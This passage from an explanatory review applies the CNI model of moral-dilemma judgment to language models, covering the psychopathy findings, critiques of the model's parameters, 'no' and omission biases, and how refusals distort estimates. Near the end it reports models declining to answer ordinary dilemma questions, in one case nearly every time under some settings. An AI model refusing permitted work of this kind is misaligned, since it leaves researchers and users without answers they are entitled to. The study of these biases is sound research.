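| Prohibited action with greater benefits, required action with greater costs | Whether I is above or below 0.5 |
| Any three conditions | C, N and I, with no test of fit |
| All four conditions | C, N and I, with a test of fit |

### The precedent of psychopathy

Psychologists have already had to revise their interpretation of one prominent "utilitarian" finding in this way. People with more psychopathic traits make the sacrificial choice more often, which was commonly taken to mean that they are more utilitarian.

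Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* describes an early finding that people who scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative outlook) and a sense of meaninglessness made more sacrificial choices. Process dissociation analysis showed that they had a lower D but no higher U. This ruled out greater concern for consequences as the explanation, but the lower D could reflect either weaker sensitivity to norms or greater readiness to act.

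Li and colleagues did separate them. They gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 869 Chinese students and compared the 174 highest scorers with the 188 lowest. Dividing the published scores by the six dilemmas in each condition gives these rates of action:

| Group | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
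| Low psychopathy | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| High psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The high scorers acted more often when a norm prohibited the action and less often when a norm required it, which is the pattern a lower N produces. Simple subtraction gives an N of about 0.40 for the low scorers and 0.19 for the high scorers, and a C of about 0.15 and 0.13 respectively. In the fitted model, holding N equal across the groups raised G² by 79.70, while holding C equal raised it by only 1.36 and holding I equal by only 0.09.

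Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies and found that psychopathy correlated negatively with all three parameters (−0.45 for N, −0.15 for C and −0.16 for I). More sacrificial choices can go with less sensitivity to consequences because lower N and I raise the sacrificial rate, which can outweigh the effect of lower C. For example, if C drops from 0.2 to 0.15, N from 0.5 to 0.2 and I from 0.5 to 0.4, the sacrificial rate rises from 40% to 56%.

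The link between psychopathy and N is very consistent across studies. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people that measured four facets of psychopathy, the link came mainly from traits such as callousness and manipulativeness, and less from impulsiveness or delinquency.

Psychopathy's links with C and I are small, and several samples did not show them. Accounts of the first two experiments, from 2017, also differ. Gawronski and Ng describe all three parameters as lower in both experiments, while Li and colleagues say that only N differed in the first. There is strong evidence that people high in psychopathy are not more sensitive to consequences than others, but weaker evidence that they are less sensitive.

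### How to judge a published claim

The same reasoning gives a procedure for checking what a study says about a language model:

1. Restate the claim in terms of C, N and I. Gawronski and colleagues argue that judgments count as utilitarian only if they vary with the consequences, and as deontological only if they vary with the norms. "The model is utilitarian" then means that C is high, and "the model has become more utilitarian" means that C has risen.
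2. Read the dilemmas and sort them into the four conditions, ignoring the study's own labels.
3. Write down the rate of action in each condition, and count refusals to answer separately, since declining to answer is not the same as choosing inaction.
4. Work out which values of C, N and I could have produced those rates, allowing for sampling error.
5. Check whether the claim is true for all of those values, for some of them or for none.

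There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim is true for every combination of values that the rates allow | For a claim about C, greater benefits and greater costs under the same norm; for a full account of N and I, at least three conditions |
| Narrowed | The claim goes too far, but a weaker claim about C, N or I is true for every combination | Enough conditions to settle part of the claim, such as both prohibited-action conditions for a claim about norms |
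| Contradicted | The claim is false for every combination | Usually the same as for support, though a low sacrificial rate is enough to contradict a claim that C is high |
| Undetermined | The claim is true for some combinations and false for others | Conditions that leave the relevant parameter open, such as a high sacrificial rate alone |

A study might conclude that the model whose sacrificial rate rose from 40% to 60% now gives more weight to consequences. If the study reports only sacrificial rates, readers can't tell whether this is true. They can if it also tested prohibited actions whose costs exceed their benefits. If the model endorsed 20% of those actions before the update and 13% after it, C has risen and the claim is supported. If the rate after the update is 40%, C is still 0.2 and the claim is contradicted.

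Now suppose that the rate is 0.40 and that the study had instead concluded that the model respects norms less. The data support only the weaker claim that norms, a preference for inaction or both restrain the model less than before. In the required-action conditions, rates of 0.60 and 0.40 would support the study's conclusion, and rates of 1.00 and 0.80 would contradict it.

None of these verdicts implies that the sacrificial rate is wrong, and the rate may be enough for some purposes, such as predicting a model's answers to similar dilemmas.

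A difference that is not statistically significant is usually not enough to contradict a claim. In Lu and colleagues' study, sensitivity to consequences (C) was 0.133 for the high scorers (95% confidence interval 0.092 to 0.174) and 0.090 for the low scorers (0.028 to 0.151). These results are compatible with no difference, but also with the high scorers being noticeably more sensitive. The claim that they are more sensitive is therefore undetermined, and contradicting it would take more data.

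## Whether the parameters measure what their names say

Sorting dilemmas into four conditions only works if respondents read the stories as the researchers do. Baron and Goodwin argue that many people read them differently. Someone who agrees to kill the student to prevent stomach cramps may be responding to a consequence or a norm that the researchers never considered. If this happens often, C and N partly measure agreement with the researchers' reading, and the parameter I partly measures how ambiguous the stories are.

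### What people thought they were choosing

In the first 2017 experiment, people acted 29% of the time when consequences and norms both opposed acting, and did nothing 32% of the time when both favoured acting. Baron and Goodwin doubted that so many people would knowingly give these "perverse" answers.

They gave 100 members of an online panel five scenarios, each in four versions. Three were new and meant to be clearer. The other two were the immune-deficiency dilemma and the abduction dilemma, in which a president decides whether to pay a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas threaten to behead. After each choice, participants said which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either one.

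Baron and Goodwin then counted the perverse answers twice, once using the researchers' classification of the dilemmas and once using each participant's own. In the second count, they treated an answer as perverse if at least one of the participant's two judgments opposed it and neither supported it.

| Dilemma and condition | Perverse by the researchers' classification | Perverse by the participant's own |
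|---|---|---|
| Abduction, prohibited action with greater costs | 26% | 7% |
| Abduction, required action with greater benefits | 32% | 4% |
| Immune deficiency, prohibited action with greater costs | 26% | 7% |
| Immune deficiency, required action with greater benefits | 40% | 9% |

Among the participants who explained their answers, one wanted to fly in specialists from the student's home country, which was not an option, and another thought that nobody should ever pay ransoms. This last view is a norm, but the researchers had counted refusing to pay for the guerrillas' weapons as a response to consequences. Baron later tried to classify the original dilemmas from their text alone but gave up after a few, as he and Goodwin admit in their 2021 rejoinder.

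The drop from 26–40% to 4–9% probably overstates how often people misread the stories, because people also adjust their judgments to fit their choices. In a second experiment with another 100 people, eight of the dilemmas set consequences against a norm, so people's judgments of the outcome and the rule should have pointed in opposite directions. The two judgments tended to agree instead, with an average correlation of 0.365, where the design implied −1. People who choose first and then decide that both the outcome and the rule support their choice can never count as perverse under their own classification of the dilemmas.

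Carelessness played a part too. In the second experiment, the less time people took, the more perverse answers they gave (a correlation of −0.63).

### Duties to step in

Baron and Goodwin's deeper objection is that researchers can't turn a prohibition into a requirement without changing other things. In the transplant dilemma, the prohibited action is to end a comatose patient's life support and take his organs for five accident victims. The required action is to inform the hospital's director in order to stop a colleague from doing this. Most people consider killing a patient worse than failing to stop someone else from killing him, so the duty to step in is weaker than the prohibition. Stepping in also has its own consequences, such as retaliation by the colleague.

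The rejoinder calculates how a weaker duty would change the estimates. A respondent who accepts prohibited actions at rates of 0.5 when benefits are greater and 0.1 when costs are greater, and required actions at rates of 0.9 and 0.5, has a C of 0.4, an N of 0.67 and an I of 0.5. If the duties in the stories are weaker, so that both required-action rates fall by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.3, N drops to 0.33 and I rises to 0.75, and the model still fits perfectly. The respondent now seems to care half as much about norms and to dislike acting, although only the stories have changed.

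### Conforming to a rule and following it

Gawronski and colleagues reply that the critique is wrong about what the parameters describe. An answer can *conform* to a rule by matching what it dictates, even if the respondent did not *follow* the rule by considering it and acting on it. A driver who stops at a red light only because the car in front has stopped conforms to the traffic rule without following it.

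C and N describe only how answers conform to consequences and norms. C is how much answers change with the costs and benefits stated in the story, and N is how much they change when the action prevents immediate harm instead of causing it. On this view, what people believe about the norms is a separate question. Gawronski and colleagues add that thoughts about norms could not explain an effect of norms if the effect were defined as requiring those thoughts.

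Gawronski and colleagues tested whether people answer as if they shared the researchers' classification. If people did not, the model should fit badly and N should be near zero. The model fitted in 21 of the 23 studies that the researchers had published with the original dilemmas, and N was clearly above zero in every group except one selected for high psychopathy.

The separate check of each dilemma, which led them to drop the abduction dilemma, also shows how much the others vary. These are rates of action from the first 2017 experiment, with the average differences worked out from them:

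| Dilemma | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs | Average effect of consequences | Average effect of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Transplant | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Immune deficiency | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In the torture dilemma, a police officer considers torturing a suspect to find either abducted children or stolen paintings. The same people look mainly sensitive to consequences in this dilemma and mainly sensitive to norms in the transplant dilemma. Their C and N are averages over one set of stories, and another set could easily give different values.

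A good overall fit can also hide a poor fit to individual dilemmas. In the torture dilemma, consequences change the rate of action by 0.49 when the action is prohibited and by 0.24 when it is required, so the model would fit badly if it were fitted to this dilemma alone.

### What each side establishes

Gawronski and colleagues are right that the parameters capture something real. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments in which C fell when the stories used "might" instead of "will" to describe outcomes, with no reliable effect on N or I. A measure of sensitivity to consequences should behave this way. They also describe a study in which people predicted coin flips and reported their own scores. People with a lower N lied more, whether the money went to them or to a charity. Misreading a few stories about hospitals and police officers is unlikely to explain that result.

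The evidence that C measures a utilitarian outlook is weaker. The researchers had expected people with a higher C to lie more when the money went to charity, but they did not. C also doesn't reliably correlate with people's self-reported impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

Baron and Goodwin are right that the checks are too weak to justify the parameters' names. N will be above zero as long as answers shift in the expected direction on average, even if a large minority of people read the stories differently. If one group contains more of these people than another, the groups will differ in N even if they respect norms equally. The fit won't reveal this if similar misreadings occur in many of the stories.

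They also show how simple errors can look like a moral difference. Suppose that a respondent's rates are 0.6 and 0.1 for prohibited actions and 0.9 and 0.4 for required ones, so that 10% of the answers are perverse wherever consequences and norms agree. If that share doubles to 20%, the rates become 0.6 and 0.2 for prohibited actions and 0.8 and 0.4 for required ones. C then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and N from 0.6 to 0.33. A language model that often misunderstands the stories could therefore seem much less sensitive to norms than a more capable model, even if both make the same choices when they understand the stories.

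Gawronski and Ng deny that the CNI model ignores the difference in strength between prohibitions and duties to step in. Someone who respects only prohibitions will refuse to act in all four conditions, and the I parameter captures that pattern. But this makes I harder to interpret, because a value of 0.75 could come from a reluctance to act or from a weak sense of duty to protect people.

It is also unclear whether requirements or prohibitions have more influence in these dilemmas. Two studies that let participants skip dilemmas found that requirements had more, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin expected. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip produced this result.

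Gawronski and colleagues concede that "sensitivity to moral norms" is not an ideal description of N, and suggest referring to actions that cause or prevent harm. For language models, the dispute supports a modest reading of the parameters. A high C means a model's answers change with the costs and benefits stated in the stories. A low C means they don't change much, because the model either gives those outcomes little weight or misjudges them.

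### Putting norms first

The estimates also depend on the order of the forks in the tree, even if everyone reads the stories correctly. In the worked example, with rates of 0.40 and 0.20 for prohibited actions and 0.80 and 0.60 for required ones, putting norms first changes C from 0.2 to about 0.33 and N from 0.5 to 0.4.

This is because norms then settle a share N of all the answers, so N equals the difference between required and prohibited actions. Consequences settle a share C of the remaining 0.60. Those answers must account for the whole difference of 0.20 between greater benefits and greater costs, so C is 0.20/0.60.

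The fit and the I parameter are the same for both trees, because both divide the answers the same way among consequences, norms and neither. A parameter that is zero in one tree is also zero in the other, as long as both trees can estimate it.

N is 2.5 times C in one tree and only 1.2 times C in the other. A language model's C can therefore be compared with human C values only if both come from the same tree.

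Comparisons between groups usually give the same result in either order, and none changed direction in Gawronski and colleagues' reanalysis. But with all six dilemmas included, the arbitrary choice of order determined whether women in the first experiment were significantly more sensitive to consequences than men. C was 0.22 for women and 0.19 for men with consequences first (p = 0.25), and 0.29 for women and 0.21 for men with norms first (p = 0.02).

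The order can also determine which parameter seems to have changed more. Baron and Goodwin give an example with two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action, greater benefits / greater costs | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.6 |
| Required action, greater benefits / greater costs | 1.0 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| C and N with consequences first | 0.40 and 0.67 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| C and N with norms first | 0.67 and 0.40 | 0.25 and 0.20 |

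With consequences first, the groups seem to differ mainly in N. With norms first, they seem to differ mainly in C.

Order matters most when perverse answers are rare. In one of the rejoinder's examples, a health provider can give everyone a screening test that saves 1,000 lives, or give a random half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. The first option is fairer, but the second saves more lives. The researchers can make either test the existing plan, and can swap the numbers so that the fairer option also saves more lives.

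Suppose that half of the answers follow fairness and half follow consequences when the two conflict, and that no answer goes against both when they agree. The rates of choosing to act are then 0.5 and 0 for prohibited actions and 1 and 0.5 for required ones, where the first rate in each pair is for actions whose benefits exceed their costs. A tree that puts consequences first gives a C of 0.5 and an N of 1, while a tree that puts norms first gives a C of 1 and an N of 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from the data which factor is stronger, and we cannot estimate I with either tree.

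Baron and Goodwin gave 118 people dilemmas of this kind, and fewer than 3% of the answers were perverse where fairness and consequences agreed. This low rate supports their view that ambiguous stories cause many of the perverse answers in the original set. A language model that reads the stories carefully and answers consistently may produce similar data, and its C and N would then depend heavily on the order of the forks.

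### Using plain differences instead

Liu and Liao object to the tree for another reason. People feel torn in a dilemma, which suggests that they weigh consequences and norms at the same time and not one after the other. Gawronski and colleagues answer that the forks represent conditional probabilities and say nothing about timing. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the order arbitrary. Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm avoids the choice by using the plain differences between rates. For the worked example, the three methods give these results:

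| Method | Consequences | Norms | Action or inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNI model, consequences first | 0.20 | 0.50 | I = 0.50 |
| CNI model, norms first | 0.33 | 0.40 | I = 0.50 |
| CAN algorithm | 0.20 | 0.40 | A = 0.50 |

Each of the first two CAN scores equals the estimate from the tree that puts that score's factor first. In Baron and Goodwin's example of the two groups, both scores fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so neither factor seems to have changed more than the other. In the screening example, both scores are 0.5.

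Liu and Liao reanalysed the ten experiments from 2017 and reached nearly the same conclusions about group differences as the CNI analysis. They go too far in saying that the CNI model overestimates N. N is larger in that model only because it is calculated as a share of the responses not determined by consequences.

The third CAN score, A, is not a substitute for I. A is the average rate of action across the four conditions, and the CNI model's equations imply that

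A = 0.5 + (1−C)(1−N)(0.5−I)

The further C and N are from zero, the closer A stays to 0.5, whatever I is. For example, a respondent with a C of 0.9, an N of 0.5 and an I of 1 always chooses inaction when neither consequences nor norms determine the answer, but has an A of 0.475. An A near 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out a strong preference for inaction. But researchers can always calculate A, even when they can't estimate I.

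The CAN algorithm also has no built-in measure of error, as Liu and Liao acknowledge, and no test of fit. Readers can partly make up for this by comparing the two differences that go into each score. In the torture dilemma, for example, the CAN score for consequences is 0.37, but the two differences are 0.49 and 0.24.

### Two meanings of "deontological"

N covers much less than most people mean by moral norms. Because the standard dilemmas involve only immediate harm and care, N does not measure whether a respondent keeps promises, tells the truth, treats people fairly or obeys the law for its own sake. People with a higher N were more honest about coin flips, but the same link may not hold in language models, and a model with an N near zero might still refuse to lie.

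A preference for inaction can also be a moral principle. Baron and Goodwin point to "first, do no harm", which is usually read as forbidding causing harm even to prevent greater harm. Someone who applies this rule whenever both options lead to some harm will tend to do nothing. Baron and Goodwin therefore regard a bias against action as one explanation of deontological answers, whereas the CNI model treats it as a rival explanation.

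Gawronski and colleagues largely agree. They accept that a high I parameter may reflect a moral aversion to causing harm, and that researchers can't use it to distinguish this aversion from a general habit of choosing inaction or, in some studies, of answering "no". But they want to keep I and N separate because the two lead to different answers when a norm requires action. In their rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin concede that it is reasonable to reserve "deontological" for factors specific to moral judgment, which would exclude a dislike of acting that also appears in non-moral decisions.

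"More deontological" may therefore mean a higher N, a higher I or both, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they do when people are asked what they would do instead of what is acceptable. Happy music lowered N in two experiments that Gawronski and Ng describe, but had no clear effect on I. Researchers who call a language model deontological should say which parameter they mean.

### What a language-model study should report

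A study should report the four rates of action for each scenario, with refusals listed separately. Readers can then calculate the parameters in either order, as well as the plain differences. If a conclusion holds only with consequences first, the study should say so. If perverse answers are too rare to estimate I, the study should leave I blank and report A and the sum of the action rates in the two conditions where consequences and norms conflict. That sum is a guide to a preference for inaction only if the prohibitions and requirements are about equally strong.

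Researchers should also check how the language model interprets the dilemmas. Xie and colleagues did a similar check with people before they measured anything. They wrote 13 everyday storylines in four versions each and asked 209 people whether the proposed behaviour was good or bad for themselves and for others. In 14 of the 52 scenarios, readers did not clearly agree with the intended answer. They dropped every storyline with a version that failed, which left six. Agreement among human readers does not show that a language model interprets a story the same way, so each model needs its own check.

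For the standard dilemmas, three questions would cover most of the ground:

- Which option has the better overall outcome, ignoring how it comes about?
- Does the action directly harm someone or directly protect someone?
- Apart from rules about outcomes, does any moral rule require or prohibit the action?

The third question needs examples, because many of Baron and Goodwin's participants did not understand what counted as a principle separate from outcomes. Researchers should ask all three questions in conversations separate from the one where the model makes its choice. Otherwise the model may adjust its reading to fit its choice, as people did. Researchers should also vary the order of the options.

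Researchers should estimate the parameters twice, once from all the scenarios and once from only those whose four versions the model interprets as intended. If C is low both times, misjudged outcomes are probably not the reason. If C is low only in the full set, researchers should conclude that the model misjudged some of the outcomes, not that it disregarded them. They should not use the model's answers to move dilemmas between conditions, because a model that describes every choice as both beneficial and required would then seem perfectly principled.

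Finally, researchers should refit the model leaving out one scenario at a time, to see how much the results depend on each. If C falls by half without the torture dilemma, much of the estimate comes from that one scenario.

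## Telling a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no"

The standard dilemmas end with a question such as "Would you give the student the medication in this case?", so "yes" always means acting and "no" always means not acting. Some language models have a *"no" bias*, a tendency to answer "no" whether "no" means acting or not acting. The CNI model treats these answers as decisions not to act, so the I parameter can be high in a language model that has no preference for inaction.

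### How a "no" bias distorts the estimates

Suppose a language model has a C of 0.4, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.5, which gives a sacrificial rate of 0.55. Now suppose it also answers "no" to a random 40% of questions without regard to their content. The bias lowers every rate of action to 60% of its original value if "yes" means acting, and raises every rate if "yes" means not acting:

| | Prohibited, greater benefits | Prohibited, greater costs | Required, greater benefits | Required, greater costs |
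|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bias | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| With the bias, "yes" means acting | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| With the bias, "yes" means not acting | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

N falls from 0.5 to 0.24 and C from 0.4 to 0.24, while I rises from 0.5 to 0.84. A researcher who used the standard wording would see a sacrificial rate of 0.33 and would probably call the model deontological, even though N has fallen. Process dissociation would support that label, because D rises from 0.75 to 0.88. The test of fit would not reveal the error, since the benefits-minus-costs difference is 0.24 under both norms.

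The researcher can expose the bias by asking "Would you withhold the medication from the student?" and, in the required-action versions, "Would you keep the student in quarantine?" The story and the options are the same, but "no" now means acting. With this wording, the sacrificial rate is 0.73 and I is 0.16, so the same model appears to be utilitarian and to prefer action.

A simple check is to add the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions. A consistent respondent answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so the shares should add up to 100%. Here the model answers "yes" to giving the drug 33% of the time and to withholding it 27% of the time. The total is 60%, and the shortfall of 40 percentage points is the size of the bias toward "no".

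Averaging the rates from the two wordings brings I back to 0.5 but leaves C and N at 0.24, because 40% of the answers still don't depend on the story. Dividing the 0.33 by 0.60 recovers the original rate of 0.55, and the same division works in the other conditions. But this correction assumes that the bias overrides answers at random. If the bias operates only when neither consequences nor norms have determined the answer, it distorts only I, so C and N need no correction.

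### Changing the wording and changing the default

A preference for inaction needs a different test, one that changes what happens if you do nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying in the road, badly injured. A friend who knows how to euthanize deer humanely is with you. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell them to euthanize the deer. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them.

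There are four possible pairs of answers. "Yes" and then "no" consistently favours euthanasia, while "no" and then "yes" consistently favours letting the deer live. Lee and colleagues classify two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

But "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that says "no" to everything would get the highest possible score for omission bias. Two more questions would separate these explanations:

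| What guides the answer | Friend waiting: have the deer euthanized? | Friend waiting: leave the deer as it is? | Friend about to start: stop them? | Friend about to start: let them go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the deer's suffering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping the deer alive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preference for inaction | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No" bias | No | No | No | No |

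Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for both a preference for inaction (omission bias) and a bias toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks, "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and the other asks, "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Leaving is the action in both cases, so answering "no" twice shows a "no" bias. The test for omission bias changes the situation so that the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, which means you can help by staying where you are.

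### How strong the biases are

Cheung and colleagues asked models either to advise people or to answer as a person would. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The first study compared them with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set an action's good and bad consequences against a moral rule, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide. The other nine were collective-action problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

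In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule. That pattern points more to a strong preference for inaction (a high I) than to strong sensitivity to norms (a high N).

The second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models, unlike people, also had a "no" bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives the sample as 490 and identifies GPT-4o as the exception.

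The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. 404 Media reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" for people and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. A double "no" is not always a contradiction in these dilemmas, because someone may be blameless whether they help or not. But this applies equally to people's answers, so it does not explain the models' larger gaps.

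The omission bias could be even larger. 404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't.

Lee and colleagues tested more models on 218 pairs of scenarios. The last column of this table, worked out from their rates, gives the share of inconsistent pairs in which both answers were "no":

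| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | "No" twice, as a share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 71% |
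| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 22% |

Lee and colleagues point out that the larger model in each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families has less omission bias. Most of the reduction comes from greater consistency. When the larger Qwen model is inconsistent, it answers "no" both times more often than the smaller one does.

These rates are for unusually contested scenarios. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini answer each from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. They kept a pair only if at least one perspective consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The average omission bias across the eight models was about 0.30 for the selected pairs, 0.17 for a random sample of all the pairs and 0.12 for a sample of the rejected ones.

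We would expect this from the CNI model. When a dilemma is so contested that neither consequences nor norms settle the answer, a preference for inaction has more opportunities to affect it. The rate of omission bias therefore depends both on how many answers are unsettled and on how often those answers favor inaction, so a rate of 0.550 does not imply an I of 0.55.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o separately, and it answered "no" twice in 6.0% of pairs and "yes" twice in 8.7%. These results fit Cheung and colleagues' second study, in which GPT-4o did not show the "no" bias. They also show no sign of a strong preference for inaction, at least in Lee and colleagues' scenarios.

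### Is it the word or the rejection?

A model may say "no" because it favours that word or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to distinguish the two with questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. He asked five models to choose between "valid" and "void", and also asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. Braun concludes that, in English, the models favour "no" whether or not it signals agreement.

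His published counts suggest otherwise. A model with a "no" bias would say "yes" too rarely to the two opposite questions, so its shares of "yes" answers would add up to less than 100%:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
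| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Braun reached the opposite conclusion because he compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question, which mean that the clause is valid, with the number of "void" answers to the neutral one. All the models did shift towards rejecting the statement when they had to agree or disagree with it. In a moral dilemma, that would mean rejecting whichever course the question proposed.

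To separate use of the word "no" from rejection itself, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, replaces "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels, such as A for yes and B for no. He tested ten newer models on dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' study, asking whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On his scale, −1 means always answering "no" and 0 means no bias.

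Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91, the largest bias of any model. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the order of the printed options accounted for the rest. Huang found no clear tendency to reject or endorse when the options had arbitrary labels, so the model's "no" answers were very little evidence of its moral views.

Someone with no view could honestly say "no" to both approving and opposing, but neutrality is unlikely to explain the result. A neutral model should have kept rejecting both after the labels changed.

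Other models favour the affirmative answer. GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning scored only −0.08 on the ordinary questions, but with arbitrary labels it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. When Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the estimates fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and were compatible with zero.

Huang also found that the biases are strongest when a model is nearly undecided. When it clearly favours one course, it usually gives consistent answers to both questions. This makes it more likely that a "no" bias mainly distorts I, although a bias as large as Sonnet 4.5's would probably affect C and N too.

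The bias also varies between kinds of question. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions in only 18% of their pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 45%, even though it answered "yes" to both versions of Himmelreich's trolley question. Researchers therefore need to test for the bias with the dilemmas they are using rather than rely on a figure from another study.

Researchers can also ask for answers in free text, since a preference for inaction that persists there cannot come from a habit of saying "no". Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify 23,035 of these answers. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and their classifications agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses of action (median correlation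 0.87).

### What training and prompting change

Both biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had both biases, while the version without this training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it counts against the idea that the models simply picked up the biases from human writing.

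Reasoning before answering can help. In Huang's tests, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70, although reasoning did not reduce every bias in every model. Lee and colleagues compared four prompts with a direct answer and found that the kind of reasoning mattered. These are averages for their eight models:

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
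| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Omission bias got worse with the two prompts that asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that models commit to inaction early and then rationalize it. Stating a principle first reduced omission bias in most models but raised it from 0.491 to 0.896 in Llama-3.1-8B.

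Of 517 cases in which a model had said "no" twice, step-by-step thinking made 270 consistent, left 174 unchanged and changed 73 to "yes" twice. A lower rate of omission bias can therefore mean that a model has begun to intervene indiscriminately. Since "no" always meant inaction in these scenarios, the improvement could come from a weaker preference for inaction, a weaker "no" bias or both.

### Refusals to answer

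Counting refusals as inaction has the same effect as a "no" bias. Pfeffer and colleagues put the footbridge dilemma to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It said "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4% of the time, gave some other answer 7.4% of the time and gave no answer 33.1% of the time. Its sacrificial rate is 40% if everything except "yes" counts as inaction, but 67% if only "yes" and "no" answers count.

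When ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet refused to answer, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed up with a standard request to choose one of the options. This supplies the missing answers, but it mixes responses to two different prompts. It would be better to report the answers to the follow-up request separately.

Refusals can also raise N if they are concentrated in certain conditions. Suppose the model in the first example has no "no" bias but declines 40% of the questions about prohibited actions and none of those about required ones. If the researcher counts refusals as inaction, the action rates are 0.33 and 0.09 for prohibited actions and 0.85 and 0.45 for required ones. Simple subtraction gives an N of about 0.65, up from 0.5. The researcher could at least tell that something was wrong, because the benefits-minus-costs difference would be 0.24 for prohibited actions but 0.40 for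 required ones.

Such refusals may depend on settings that have nothing to do with morality. Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the options in two veterinary dilemmas 480 times under each of several settings. It refused at least 471 of the 480 times with reasoning off or at low effort, but never with a fixed reasoning budget. Counting refusals as inaction would have made the same model seem unwilling to act under some settings but not others.

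### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

The kind of question matters even when respondents always answer. Gawronski and Ng found a higher N and a lower I for "acceptable" questions than for "would you" questions, and these differences can cancel out exactly in the sacrificial rate. For example, if C is 0.2 for both questions, the sacrificial rate is 0.44 both when N is 0.5 and I is 0.4 ("acceptable") and when N is 0.4 and I is 0.5 ("would you").

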